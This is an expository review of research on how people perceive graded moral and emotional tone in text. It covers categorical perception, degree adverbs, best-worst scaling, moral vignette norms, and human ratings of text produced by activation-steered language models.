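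Birnbaum proposed a range model, in which a pair seems worse than its average when the two acts are far apart:

M = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + ω|s₁ − s₂| / (s₁ + s₂)

In this formula, s and M are 10 minus the wrongness rating, so higher values mean *less* wrong. The estimate for ω was about −2.5. The value of s is 8.8 for the dime and 1.95 for the dog. With equal weights, their average is 5.4, and the last term lowers it to 3.8. On the original scale, the pair has a wrongness of 6.2, compared with 4.6 for a plain average and 8.1 for poisoning the dog alone. According to the model, the serious act affects the pair's rating more, but adding the trivial act still lowers it.

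People might also produce the same data by giving extra weight to serious acts, and Birnbaum could not clearly distinguish that explanation from the range model. The practical gain over simple averaging is also modest, because the additive formula's predictions already correlated at 0.94 and 0.95 with the actual judgments.

These results are evidence against scoring a text with several value statements by giving every sentence a fixed weight. Suppose an answer about the dented car mildly recommends leaving a note and then harshly condemns anyone who drives off. If readers treat sentences as Birnbaum's students treated acts, the answer will seem harsher than the average of its two sentences. Adding more mild sentences might even make the answer seem softer, whereas a score that sums supportive statements would rise.

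It is less certain how this applies to warm endorsements. The worse act in each of Birnbaum's pairs was both more extreme and more negative, so either property could have given it the extra influence. An answer that combines faint and glowing praise for honesty will seem close to glowing if extremity matters, but the faint praise will make it seem less warm if negativity matters. Pairs of endorsing sentences would distinguish the two explanations, because the more extreme sentence in each pair is also the more positive one.

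## Tests for sharp category boundaries in moral judgment

When people rated impure acts such as eating flesh from a dead person, their judgments depended more on whether the act occurred than on the amount eaten, which made little difference. Readers might likewise see only a few distinct tones in text generated with a smoothly rising steering coefficient. This idea combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people sort acts or texts into groups, such as right and wrong. The second is that they report only a few levels, as when a rater uses just 2, 4 and 6 on a 7-point scale. The third is that they tell equally spaced items apart more easily when the items fall on opposite sides of a boundary than when they fall within the same group.

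Only this last pattern of discrimination is categorical perception. Sorting items into categories or reporting only a few levels doesn't imply it. A teacher who passes two essays may know that one is much better, and a rater who uses only 2, 4 and 6 may notice differences that those ratings don't record.

### Labelling and discriminating

The standard test for a sharp category boundary comes from research on speech. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the sounds "b" and "p", which differ mainly in how soon the voice starts. The delay is about 0 milliseconds for a typical "b" and 40 for a typical "p", with a boundary near 20. Listeners first label sounds along this continuum. Then they try to tell apart the two sounds in each of several pairs, where the difference in delay is the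 same for every pair. In the usual version, called ABX, they hear sounds A and B, followed by a sound X that repeats one of them, and say which one.

Categorical perception predicts near-guessing within a category and a peak in accuracy at the boundary. The labels also predict how high the peak should be. Suppose a person remembers only a label for each item, and gives a particular label to A with probability a and to B with probability b. If A and B get different labels, the person picks the one whose label matches X's, and otherwise guesses. The expected proportion of correct answers is

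P = 0.5 + 0.5(a − b)²

The table applies this to six imaginary answers about the dented car, ordered by firmness. For comparison, the last column shows what to expect if readers' impressions rise evenly and readers get 70% of neighbouring pairs right.

| Pair of answers | Labelled "condemnation" | Correct if readers keep only the label | Correct if impressions rise evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
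| 1 and 2 | 0% and 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 and 3 | 0% and 10% | 50.5% | 70% |
| 3 and 4 | 10% and 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 4 and 5 | 90% and 100% | 50.5% | 70% |
| 5 and 6 | 100% and 100% | 50% | 70% |

### Faces between two emotions

Emotional faces are a useful model for value tone because a computer can blend two expressions in equal steps. Calder, Young and colleagues (1996), in *Categorical perception of morphed facial expressions*, made photographic blends that ran, for example, from happiness to sadness. Participants divided each series into two sections with a boundary between them. In the ABX task, participants could tell a happy face from a sad one more easily than they could tell apart two happy faces that were physically just as different. How they labeled the faces also predicted how well they could tell them apart.

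Matsuda, Fujimura and colleagues (2013), in *The implicit processing of categorical and dimensional strategies*, showed 22 Japanese adults nine faces blended from happiness to fear in steps of 12.5 percentage points. In separate tasks, participants labelled the faces and distinguished between pairs 25 points apart. They were best at distinguishing the faces with 75% and 50% happiness. If they had perceived the expressions in proportion to the blend, all seven pairs should have been about equally easy to distinguish.

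People can still perceive differences within a category when there is a peak at the boundary. *Facial expression megamix* reports the same peak, but people also took longer to identify an emotion as the face moved away from the pure expression, and they had some idea of which emotions it combined. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* suggests that a continuous but uneven response to faces could produce a peak even without categories. For example, if six evenly spaced faces make impressions of 0, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10, the middle pair is the easiest to tell apart, although every face makes a different impression.

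This objection applies more strongly to steered text than to faces, because a peak between settings 4 and 6 could occur simply because the text changes most between those settings.

The faces also changed from one emotion to another, whereas a control for honesty makes a single value stronger. Matsuda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which people placed faces on a grid of pleasantness and arousal instead of naming an emotion. Category boundaries still influenced ratings of pleasantness, but not of arousal. Value tone might similarly have a boundary between rejection and endorsement but none between mild and strong endorsement. This is a guess, though, because the experiments used faces rather than text.

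### Perception or memory?

In an ABX task, people have to remember A and B until X appears. Their memory of the exact sound may fade sooner than the label "b", which would force them to rely on labels even if they had heard the difference clearly. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe work by Schouten and colleagues that compared several discrimination tasks using the same sounds. The less a task demanded of memory, the better people discriminated within a category. In the least demanding task, accuracy was unrelated to the category boundary. Roberson and colleagues found in 2009 that the peak in discrimination at colour boundaries disappeared when people saw the colours at the same time.

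*The myth of categorical perception* (2022) says it is widely known among speech researchers that categorical perception is an artefact of task demands. The evidence from faces is more favourable. Calder and colleagues tested whether memory, or the use of a single series between two extremes, could explain their results, and found no support for either.

Readers who see two long answers one after the other may well remember the categories "advice" and "condemnation" better than the exact tone. Showing the answers side by side reduces that problem but makes the ABX task trivial, because readers can match X to A or B by comparing the words. Readers should instead judge which of two differently worded answers takes the firmer stand.

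### Twenty violations in 190 pairs

In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude*, Powell and Horne timed people as they chose the more severe of two violations. They tested all 190 pairs from a set of 20 violations, whose relative severity they had established in a preliminary study. The response times showed two patterns that also occur when people compare numbers, sizes or brightness.

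In the distance effect, people compare two items faster when the items are further apart. *Time to Decide?* (Frosch, McCloy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example that people judge whether 9 is greater than 2 faster than whether 4 is greater than 2. A person who remembered every violation only as "wrong" would have no basis for judging whether lying or murder is worse, and no reason to decide faster when the gap between two violations was wider.

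This is good evidence against a single category of wrong acts, but weaker evidence against several ordered levels. Suppose people sort the 20 violations into four levels of five, and take two seconds to choose between violations on the same level and one second to choose between violations on different levels.

| Ranks apart | Pairs | Pairs within one level | Mean time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
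| 1 | 19 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 5 or more | 120 | 0 | 1.00 |

The mean time to choose falls steadily over the first few ranks of separation, even though these people perceive only four levels. To rule out such levels, an experimenter has to show that times keep falling among pairs that are already far apart, or that people choose consistently between violations at the same level.

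A distance effect may also reflect the order of items rather than the size of the gaps between them. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught students new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. In the response times of the 19 students they analysed, the gap between 3 and 7 counted as one step, not four. The error rates fitted both accounts about equally well. One explanation is that people learn how often each symbol is the larger one in a pair, which depends only on its rank. If people compare violations in a similar way, the distance effect can't show whether severity grows linearly or logarithmically.

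The other pattern in the moral judgments was the semantic congruity effect. People compare two large items faster when asked which is larger, and two small items faster when asked which is smaller. For violations, people would compare two grave crimes faster when asked "Which is worse?" and two petty ones faster when asked "Which is less bad?"

Frosch and colleagues explain this with a reference point that the question sets. If the question is about the worst act, people count from the top of the list. The second and third items then have a rank ratio of 2 to 3, while the ninth and tenth have a ratio of 9 to 10 and are harder to tell apart. If the question is about the mildest act, people count from the bottom, and the pairs near the bottom become easier to tell apart. The wording can only have this effect if people know roughly how severe both acts are, which the label "wrong" alone would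 not tell them.

That knowledge could still be coarse. Cech, Shoben and Love (1990), in *Multiple Congruity Effects in Judgments of Magnitude*, found separate congruity effects within sets of large objects and sets of small ones, even when pairs from both sets were shown in the same session. They interpret these effects as a sign that people have formed categories ordered by size. Another account attributes the effect to the decision itself. Leth-Steensen, Petrusic and Shaki (2014), in *Enhancing semantic congruity effects with category-contingent comparative judgments*, found that the effect grew much larger when the question depended on whether both items were large or small. Models in which people accumulate evidence until they can answer had predicted this result.

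Powell and Horne conclude that people represent severity as a continuous magnitude. This is plausible, but response times alone don't rule out the possibility that people use a few ordered levels instead. The study also can't show whether people distinguish degrees of severity best near a category boundary, because participants compared 20 different acts rather than slightly stronger and weaker descriptions of one act.

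### The case for categories

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, argue that making a moral judgment means categorizing something as morally right, morally wrong or not morally relevant. In their view, people do this with the same skills they use to form a category like "things to pack". Just as frequent travelers get quicker at forming that category, people who repeatedly encounter an act as an example of wrongdoing get quicker at calling it wrong, and with enough practice the judgment becomes automatic.

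McHugh and colleagues use this account to explain moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that a harmless taboo act is wrong but can't say why. People hear others condemn such acts but rarely hear anyone discuss the reasons, so they learn the category without a justification for it. McHugh and colleagues note that people have similar trouble explaining why an imaginary creature is or isn't a cat.

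On this account, wording can also influence the category. McHugh and colleagues contrast "massacre of innocent civilians" with "collateral damage". A small change in phrasing could move a text across a boundary, even if a larger change elsewhere had little effect.

But all of this supports the view that people sort acts into moral categories, and people can do that while still making fine distinctions within a category. McHugh and colleagues point out that murder and the theft of office supplies both count as wrong, although one may cause shock and the other barely mild contempt. They also suggest that people arrange their general moral categories by severity. Their account therefore doesn't predict that two wrongs will seem alike, and the graded response times don't refute it. If boundaries move with the situation, as their emphasis on context implies, experimenters using the standard test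 need to collect labels and discrimination judgments in the same setting.

Research on rating scales gives another reason to doubt that people's answers reflect a finely graded internal scale. *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) studied scales on which people judge whether the difference between two options is morally relevant. Changing the number of possible responses from odd to even could change the kind of judgment people expressed as well as its strength. The proposed explanation is that the scale changes the meaning of the question. An odd number of responses includes a midpoint, which suggests that "no difference" is a reasonable answer, while an even number forces people to lean one way.

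The experiments tested and rejected several simpler explanations based on measurement error. The paper concludes that people form their expressed judgments on the spot, and that these judgments don't necessarily reflect stable moral commitments.

A rating scale for value tone could itself create a sharp boundary. A neutral list of pros and cons can get a 4 on a 7-point scale from "strongly opposes honesty" to "strongly supports honesty". A 6-point scale has no midpoint, so raters have to give the list a 3 or a 4, and they may infer that every answer takes a side. Their ratings could then jump from one side to the other near neutral, even if their impressions change gradually. An experimenter who finds such a jump should check whether it remains when the scale has a midpoint.

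### How averaging hides steps

Averages cause the opposite mistake by hiding sharp boundaries. For example, ten raters might score the firmness of answers written at settings 0 to 10, with each rater perceiving only two kinds of answer and scoring them 1 or 6. One rater switches from 1 to 6 at setting 1, another at setting 2, and so on up to the last at setting 10.

| Setting | Raters who answer 1 | Raters who answer 6 | Mean rating |
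| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

The mean rises by exactly 0.5 at every setting, so it is perfectly linear. But this doesn't describe any of the ten raters, who never gave a 2, 3, 4 or 5. Mean ratings of text steered toward an emotion can also rise smoothly even if each rater's scores jump.

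To recover the steps, an experimenter can align each rater's curve at that rater's own boundary before averaging. The mean is then 1 below the boundary and 6 above it. The boundaries have to come from separate data, because ratings always contain some noise, and aligning noisy curves at their largest jumps produces a step in the average even if no real step exists. Matsuda and colleagues avoided this by taking each person's boundary from the labelling task and using it to align measurements of brain activity.

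Averaging repeated answers from one person has a similar effect. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe a listener who hears only "b" or "p" but sometimes mishears a delay of 15 milliseconds as 25. This listener's answers near the boundary vary from trial to trial, so the average curve slopes gently. Another listener might hear a sound as 60% like "b" and choose "b" every time. This produces a sharp step even though the listener's perception is graded. Researchers therefore can't tell from the slope of a two-label curve whether perception was graded.

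Young children's labelling curves are shallower than older children's because their labels are noisier, not because they hear finer grades. McMurray and colleagues tracked children's eye movements in 2018 and found that the younger ones were less sensitive to differences within a category.

Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend a visual analogue scale, on which people can give intermediate answers by marking a point along a line between two labels. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes earlier work in which some listeners used only the ends of the line and others used all of it. *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”* separates the two groups with a statistic that measures whether a person's answers form two clusters. A habit of giving extreme answers might also produce two clusters, so researchers need to measure how well people can tell the stimuli apart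 as well.

### A decisive experiment on value tone

The studies above used faces, speech sounds, colours, numbers and immoral acts, so they don't settle how readers perceive value tone. An experiment to settle this could use answers to everyday questions, written at nine settings of an honesty control. Answers to the same question should describe the same act, so that only the tone varies. Each setting also needs several differently worded answers, or readers may learn to rely on a single word.

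Each reader would label individual answers as "advice" or "condemnation" and mark their firmness on a line. The same reader would then see answers two settings apart and say which takes the firmer stand for honesty. Some pairs would appear side by side, and others one after the other with a delay, to show how much depends on memory. If a reader keeps only the labels, and calls the milder answer a condemnation with probability a and the firmer one with probability b, the expected proportion correct is

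P = 0.5 + 0.5(b − a)

With labelling rates of 10% and 90%, that is 90%. For two answers that the reader always calls condemnations, it is 50%.

Using readers' paired comparisons to space the settings evenly would remove any peak in detection, because Thurstone's method defines equal distances as ones that readers detect equally often. The experimenter should instead keep the settings fixed and compare readers who place the boundary differently. If one reader starts to see condemnation at setting 3 and another at setting 7, their peaks should fall in different places if perception is categorical, but in the same place if the peaks come from a sudden change in the model's wording. If nearly all readers share a boundary, this comparison fails, and the experimenter needs a second set of texts whose wording changes at a different pace.

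Nine settings give seven pairs that are two steps apart. Thirty judgments per pair make 210 judgments, which take 70 minutes at 20 seconds each, and the delayed version doubles that. At 75% correct, the difference between one pair and the other six would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points for one reader. A single reader's results could therefore show a peak of 20 points but not one of 5. If 50 readers differed only by chance, averaging their results after lining up their boundaries would reduce the standard error to a little over 1 point.

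| Explanation | Marks on the line | Pairs side by side | Pairs after a delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graded impressions and graded memory | Spread out | No peak | No peak |
| Graded impressions, but memory for labels | Spread out | No peak | Peak at each reader's boundary |
| Categorical perception | Clustered | Peak at each reader's boundary | Peak at each reader's boundary |
| Wording changes abruptly at one setting | Jump at that setting | Peak at the same setting for everyone | Peak at the same setting for everyone |

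Even when readers compare answers side by side, a peak in accuracy at each reader's boundary could come from an impression that changes continuously but unevenly, as it could with faces. The best check is how accurately readers distinguish answers within the same level. If they pick the firmer of two condemnations only half the time, as they would by guessing, a developer would lose little by replacing the numbered settings with named levels such as "advises" and "condemns". If they are right 65% of the time, they can perceive differences that those names would hide.

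## Degree words and human intensity scales for text

A writer who calls driving off "slightly wrong", "very wrong" or "extremely wrong" changes the tone of the sentence but not the facts. In an early study by Mosier, recounted by Hersh and Caramazza, people rated how favourable evaluative adjectives were, including some paired with intensifiers such as "very" and "extremely". The intensifiers moved the adjectives further from neutral, so "very" should make "good" more favourable and "bad" less favourable.

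The psychologist Norman Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, built on this finding with a more exact rule, that a degree adverb multiplies an adjective's distance from neutral. If K is the neutral point, s is how far the adjective lies above or below it, and c is the adverb's multiplier, the value of the phrase is

x = K + cs

An adjective on its own has a multiplier of 1. The table applies the rule to three adjectives. The scale values and multipliers are invented, and the neutral point is 0.

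| Adverb | Multiplier | "questionable" | "wrong" | "wicked" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slightly | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| (none) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| very | 1.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 | −3.75 |
| extremely | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |

"Extremely wrong" has a value of 1.5 × (−2) = −3, the same as "wicked" on its own. Replacing "slightly" with "extremely" shifts the value of "questionable" by 1 point and that of "wicked" by 3. If a steering control changed only the adverbs in a model's answers, its effect on tone would therefore depend on which adjectives the answers contained. The steps within a column can also differ in size. Here, adding "very" to "wrong" changes its value half as much as removing "slightly" from "slightly wrong".

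To test the rule, an experimenter can plot the value of each phrase against the value of its adjective alone. The points for each adverb should fall on a straight line with its own slope, and all the lines should cross at the neutral point.

The claim that strong words move further depends on the scale, however. On one side of neutral, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(cs) = log c + log s

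On a logarithmic scale, "extremely" moves "questionable" and "wicked" by the same amount. Rescaling the ratings can alter the size of the change but not its direction, as long as the phrases stay in the same order. The same problem arose in Birnbaum's (1974) *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, in which participants rated the likeableness of people described by two adjectives. The effect of one adjective grew with the likeableness of the other, but rescaling the ratings could remove this pattern. The pattern could therefore have come from how participants combined the adjectives or from uneven use of the rating scale.

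It is also unclear how many words follow Cliff's rule. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, Cliff (1955) looked for a "law of word mixture" and, if it held for enough words, planned to redefine the class as the words that obeyed it. This is a reasonable way to find words that behave alike, but it can't show that degree words in general are multipliers, because it excludes the exceptions. *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (Cliff, 1960) extended the work to other countries and concluded only that this kind of analysis "may have some utility" for comparing languages.

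The linguists Kennedy and McNally later gave a reason to expect exceptions. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, they argue that the effect of a degree word depends on whether the adjective's scale has an end point, and on whether its standard is absolute or varies with context. "Honest" and "dishonest" seem to differ in this way. A small lie is enough to make someone "slightly dishonest", but "slightly honest" is odd, perhaps because "honest" normally implies the absence of lies. A single multiplier for "slightly" would give both phrases a value and would not reflect this difference.

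### Can people judge sentences in ratios?

Magnitude estimation asks people for ratios directly, so it might seem to solve the scale problem. Linguists have used it to measure acceptability, or how good or bad a sentence sounds to a speaker of the language. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) describes the argument that researchers can measure acceptability the same way they measure brightness and loudness.

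This works only if people can judge how many times more acceptable one sentence is than another. Jon Sprouse tested that assumption in 2011 with techniques adapted from psychophysics. In a loudness experiment, for example, a listener might make a sound twice as loud as a reference, then make another three times as loud as that. Tripling first and then doubling should produce the same final loudness.

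Sprouse found that participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability. In *Judgment Data*, Schütze and Sprouse suggest that participants may treat magnitude estimation as an ordinary rating scale with no upper limit. One possible reason is that acceptability has no meaningful zero. Likeableness may not have one either.

In magnitude estimation, people could give every sentence a different number, but in practice they reuse a few round ones, such as multiples of five or ten. Schütze and Sprouse also cite Weskott and Fanselow, who compared magnitude estimation with a bounded rating scale on several types of German sentence. Magnitude estimation was no more sensitive, and its results varied more.

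Like the experiments behind the subtractive theory, this is a reason to distrust "twice as honest" as a description of text. The analogy is imperfect because value tone has a neutral point that could serve as a zero, which acceptability may lack. But readers may treat neutral as just the middle of a scale, and researchers would need to run a test like Sprouse's on tone to find out.

Schütze and Sprouse also describe simpler methods. Asking people which of two sentences is more acceptable detects small differences well, but it doesn't show whether both sentences are near the top or bottom of the scale. Ratings show roughly where each sentence falls. Researchers can correct for some differences in how people use the scale by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by that person's standard deviation. This makes a rater who uses only 3 to 5 on a 7-point scale comparable with one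 who uses 1 to 7. The correction can't even out unequal gaps between scale points, though, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale at once.

### Best-worst scaling

Researchers use best-worst scaling, an efficient form of comparison, to grade large sets of text. An annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. For example, four sentences might call driving off "unforgivable", "wrong", "unfair" and "not ideal". If an annotator picks "unforgivable" as the most condemning and "not ideal" as the least, those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except "wrong" and "unfair" (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017).

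Each item appears in several sets of four. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual formula for its score:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

Suppose the sentence with "wrong" appears in eight sets, and ten people judge each set. If they choose it as the most condemning 28 times and the least condemning 12 times, its score is (28 − 12)/80 = 0.2. Scores run from −1, for an item people always choose as the least condemning, to 1, for one they always choose as the most.

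Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a 9-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Comparing every pair would have required more than five million questions. Best-worst scaling used 6,414 sets of four terms, and ten people judged each set. For the rating scale, 20 people rated each term, so both methods used about 64,000 annotations.

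The ratings were not very stable. When a worker rated the same term again minutes to days later, the rating changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps.

To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the annotations in two, ranked the terms using each half separately, and correlated the two rankings. The table shows the average correlations over 100 splits.

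| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with degree adverbs | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with modal verbs, such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling has a small overall advantage, but it reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the ratings needed. It did much better than ratings on negation and modal verbs, which matters because model answers contain so many hedges. Correlations are lower for both methods in the last row because the phrases are all mildly positive and therefore close together.

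The comparison probably makes best-worst scaling look somewhat more reliable than it is, because both halves of the annotations came from the same sets of four terms. A term that happened to appear with very positive terms would score too low in both halves, and the correlation would not reveal the error. A stricter test would use new sets for the second half.

### A score that mostly records rank

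High reliability also doesn't mean that the scores have the right spacing. Suppose that annotators all agree and never make mistakes, and that the sets are random draws from a long list. If p is the share of the list that is weaker than a given text, that text is the strongest of four when all three others are weaker, which has a probability of p³. It is the weakest with a probability of (1 − p)³. Its score is therefore

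score = p³ − (1 − p)³

This formula does not account for how far apart the texts are. A text firmer than 80% of the list scores 0.512 − 0.008, or about 0.50. If the researcher adds harsher texts until the first text is firmer than only half the list, its score falls to 0, even though neither the text nor anyone's impression of it has changed.

Real annotators sometimes confuse texts that are close together, which puts some information about distance back into the scores. But the scores still depend heavily on the other texts in the list, much as ratings do in range-frequency theory. Best-worst scaling removes the effect of people's habits in using number scales, but not this effect of context. Two projects that used different lists can't compare their scores directly unless the lists share some texts.

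For the same reason, a linear relationship between best-worst scores and a steering coefficient would be weak evidence that readers perceive equal steps, because the linearity could come from how the researcher chose the items on the list.

### What modifiers do to sentiment

The same 3,207 terms provide a later check on the idea of fixed multipliers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, compared each phrase's best-worst score with that of the word being modified within it.

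Modal verbs made positive words less positive, by 0.32 on average, and negative words less negative, by 0.24. Words with extreme scores shifted the most, as they would if modals multiplied each score by a number below 1. "Would" can also outweigh "very". "Easy" scored 0.598 but "would be very easy" scored 0.431, and "would be very" lowered the scores of eight positive words by 0.19 on average. If tone works the same way, "it would be very wrong to drive off" could seem milder than "it is wrong to drive off".

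A multiplier describes the effect of negation less well. Some automatic systems reverse a word's score, which means multiplying it by −1, and others shift it by a fixed amount. Neither rule matched people's judgments. For example, "good", "easy" and "better" have similar scores, but "never" affects them very differently.

| Word | Score alone | Score with "never" | Implied multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
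| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.97 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.19 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | 1.37 |

"Never better" is positive because people use it to mean that things are going very well. No rule about "never" alone could predict that.

Degree adverbs had smaller and less consistent effects. On average, they changed the scores of positive words by 0.20 and those of negative words by 0.17, and for roughly a third of the phrases the change was too small to count as perceptible. The word "highly" consistently strengthened positive words, while "fairly" and "relatively" weakened them. "Certainly" made "important" about 0.21 more positive but "hope" about 0.31 less positive.

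This last result rules out a fixed multiplier for "certainly", but it isn't a clean counterexample to Cliff, because "certainly" expresses confidence more than degree and "hope" isn't an adjective. The scale also stops at −1, which makes it hard to tell whether intensifiers multiply. "Severe" already scores −0.833, so an adverb can lower it by at most 0.167, while a multiplier of 1.5 would require a score of −1.25. Adverbs could therefore shift the scores of strong words less than those of mild ones, even if readers felt the opposite.

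Kiritchenko and Mohammad also estimated the "least perceptible difference" in sentiment. For each distance between two terms' scores, they calculated how often annotators' choices agreed with the order of the scores. Agreement was above 50%, with 99.9% confidence, once the distance exceeded 0.069 on a scale 2 units long.

The 0.069 threshold is much looser than the usual just noticeable difference, which requires people to be right about 75% of the time. It also depends on the amount of data. With more annotations, a researcher could be confident that agreement exceeded 50% at even smaller distances, without any change in what people perceive. A developer who divided the scale's range of 2 by 0.069 to choose the levels of a tone control would get 29, which is more than people can reliably tell apart.

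### Short texts with moral ratings

Sentiment differs from value tone. For example, "It is a terrible shame that honest people lose out" uses negative words but supports honesty. Best-worst scaling can also grade longer texts for qualities other than sentiment, and *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* used it to grade the intensity of emotion in whole tweets. Emotion scores can't replace value scores either, because an angry tweet can support a value or attack it.

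Psychologists have also collected ratings of explicitly moral texts. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are 132 descriptions of behaviour, each 14 to 17 words long and beginning with "You see". Most show someone violating one of the moral concerns in moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness, loyalty or purity. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes several, including one about a boy who jumps to the front of a line because a friend works there. Other vignettes describe odd but harmless behaviour, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, for comparison.

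About 30 US adults rated how wrong the act in each vignette was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers kept only vignettes that at least 60% of raters assigned to the intended kind of violation. Average wrongness ranged from 2.0 for violations of loyalty to 2.8 for violations of purity, compared with 0.2 for the odd but harmless acts. Experimenters studying moral judgment can use these averages to choose different kinds of violations that people consider about equally wrong.

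The ratings can't serve as norms for value tone, because the researchers controlled sentence structure, length and readability so that any differences would come from the acts described.

Cliff's problem also applies to the response labels, which were "not at all wrong", "not too wrong", "somewhat wrong", "very wrong" and "extremely wrong", because the scoring treats them as evenly spaced. If "somewhat" multiplies by 0.7, "very" by 1.25 and "extremely" by 1.5, the step from "somewhat wrong" to "very wrong" is more than twice as large as the step from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong", yet each adds one point to the score. The curve would therefore be too steep at the top if raters followed the meanings of the words, but not if they ignored the words and spread their answers evenly.

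*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* also collected graded ratings of acts, using 150 short scenarios about topics such as honesty, lying and compassion. People rated each scenario on 13 qualities, including harm, illegality, emotional intensity and moral appropriateness, on 7-point scales. Because the same text has separate ratings for emotion and morality, a researcher can check whether one is a proxy for the other. The scenarios are written in the first person (in one, the narrator lends money to a struggling musician), so the narrator's attitude could influence the ratings. But comparing scenarios can't isolate that influence, because they also describe different acts.

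A more recent set comes from *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025), which studied how people dehumanise those who behave immorally. It has 61 descriptions of behaviour, many adapted from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and covers breaches of civility as well as morality. Its designers tried to focus attention on the behaviour itself and limit other influences, so the descriptions again vary little in tone.

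A researcher could turn such vignettes into a test of tone by writing several versions of each. The boy might skip the line, "unfairly" skip it, or "shamelessly" skip it while others wait. One group of readers would choose the most and least condemning versions from sets of four, and another would rate how wrong the act is. If the rewording changed judgments of how condemning the text is much more than ratings of how wrong the act is, readers would be responding to the wording and not just to a worse-sounding act.

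## Human ratings of text from a steered model

Steering a model gives a researcher less control over a text than adding "unfairly" or "shamelessly" to a vignette. The added word leaves the act the same, but steering changes the model's activations, which can change what the text describes as well as its wording. For moral values, most of the evidence is about how the output changes with the steering coefficient, not how readers judge it. The studies that asked people to judge steered text used emotions such as disgust and joy, which are only a proxy for value tone.

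### How activation steering works

Steering starts with two sets of texts, one that has the desired quality and one that lacks it. To steer toward joy, a researcher might collect joyful comments and comments that express other emotions. The researcher runs both sets through the model and records its activations at a chosen layer, one of the stages of processing between the input and the next word. The researcher averages the activations for each set and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, v.

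While the model writes, software multiplies this vector by the steering coefficient α and adds the result to the activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones have thousands. If the average activations are (3, 1) for joyful texts and (1, 2) for the others, the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1). Adding it to activations of (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5) with a coefficient of 0.5 and (3, 0) with a coefficient of 1.

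Equal steps in the steering coefficient move the activations at the steered layer by equal amounts. The text may not change evenly, because later layers transform the activations nonlinearly and the model then converts its scores for possible next words into probabilities.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models toward care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They made the steering vectors from an expanded version of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. They expressed steering strength as ρ, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer. The same ρ therefore means the same relative size of push in every model, but not necessarily the same effect.

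The models then answered a moral questionnaire with five options per item. They wrote no text. For each item, Yu and colleagues took the probability p(t) that the model assigned to each answer t, and calculated the expected rating:

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

They averaged these ratings over the items for each foundation. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, so S is 3.70. If steering changes the probabilities to 2%, 6%, 15%, 42% and 35%, S rises to 4.02. The most likely answer is 4 both times, so someone who saw only that answer would notice no change.

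To measure the effect of steering, Yu and colleagues tested seven values of ρ between −0.20 and 0.20 at every layer and fitted a straight line to the changes in S. A layer passed if the line sloped upward, the slope was statistically significant, and the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores (R² ≥ 0.90). From the layers that passed, they chose the one with the steepest slope. At least one layer passed for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

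This shows that nearly every model has a layer where steering changes the questionnaire score roughly linearly. It doesn't show that the response is usually linear, because the filter removed the layers where it wasn't. So many passes are unlikely to be due to chance, since seven random points rarely reach an R² of 0.90. However, a visibly curved response can also reach that value, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. The range of steering strengths was narrow because stronger steering began to lower some models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

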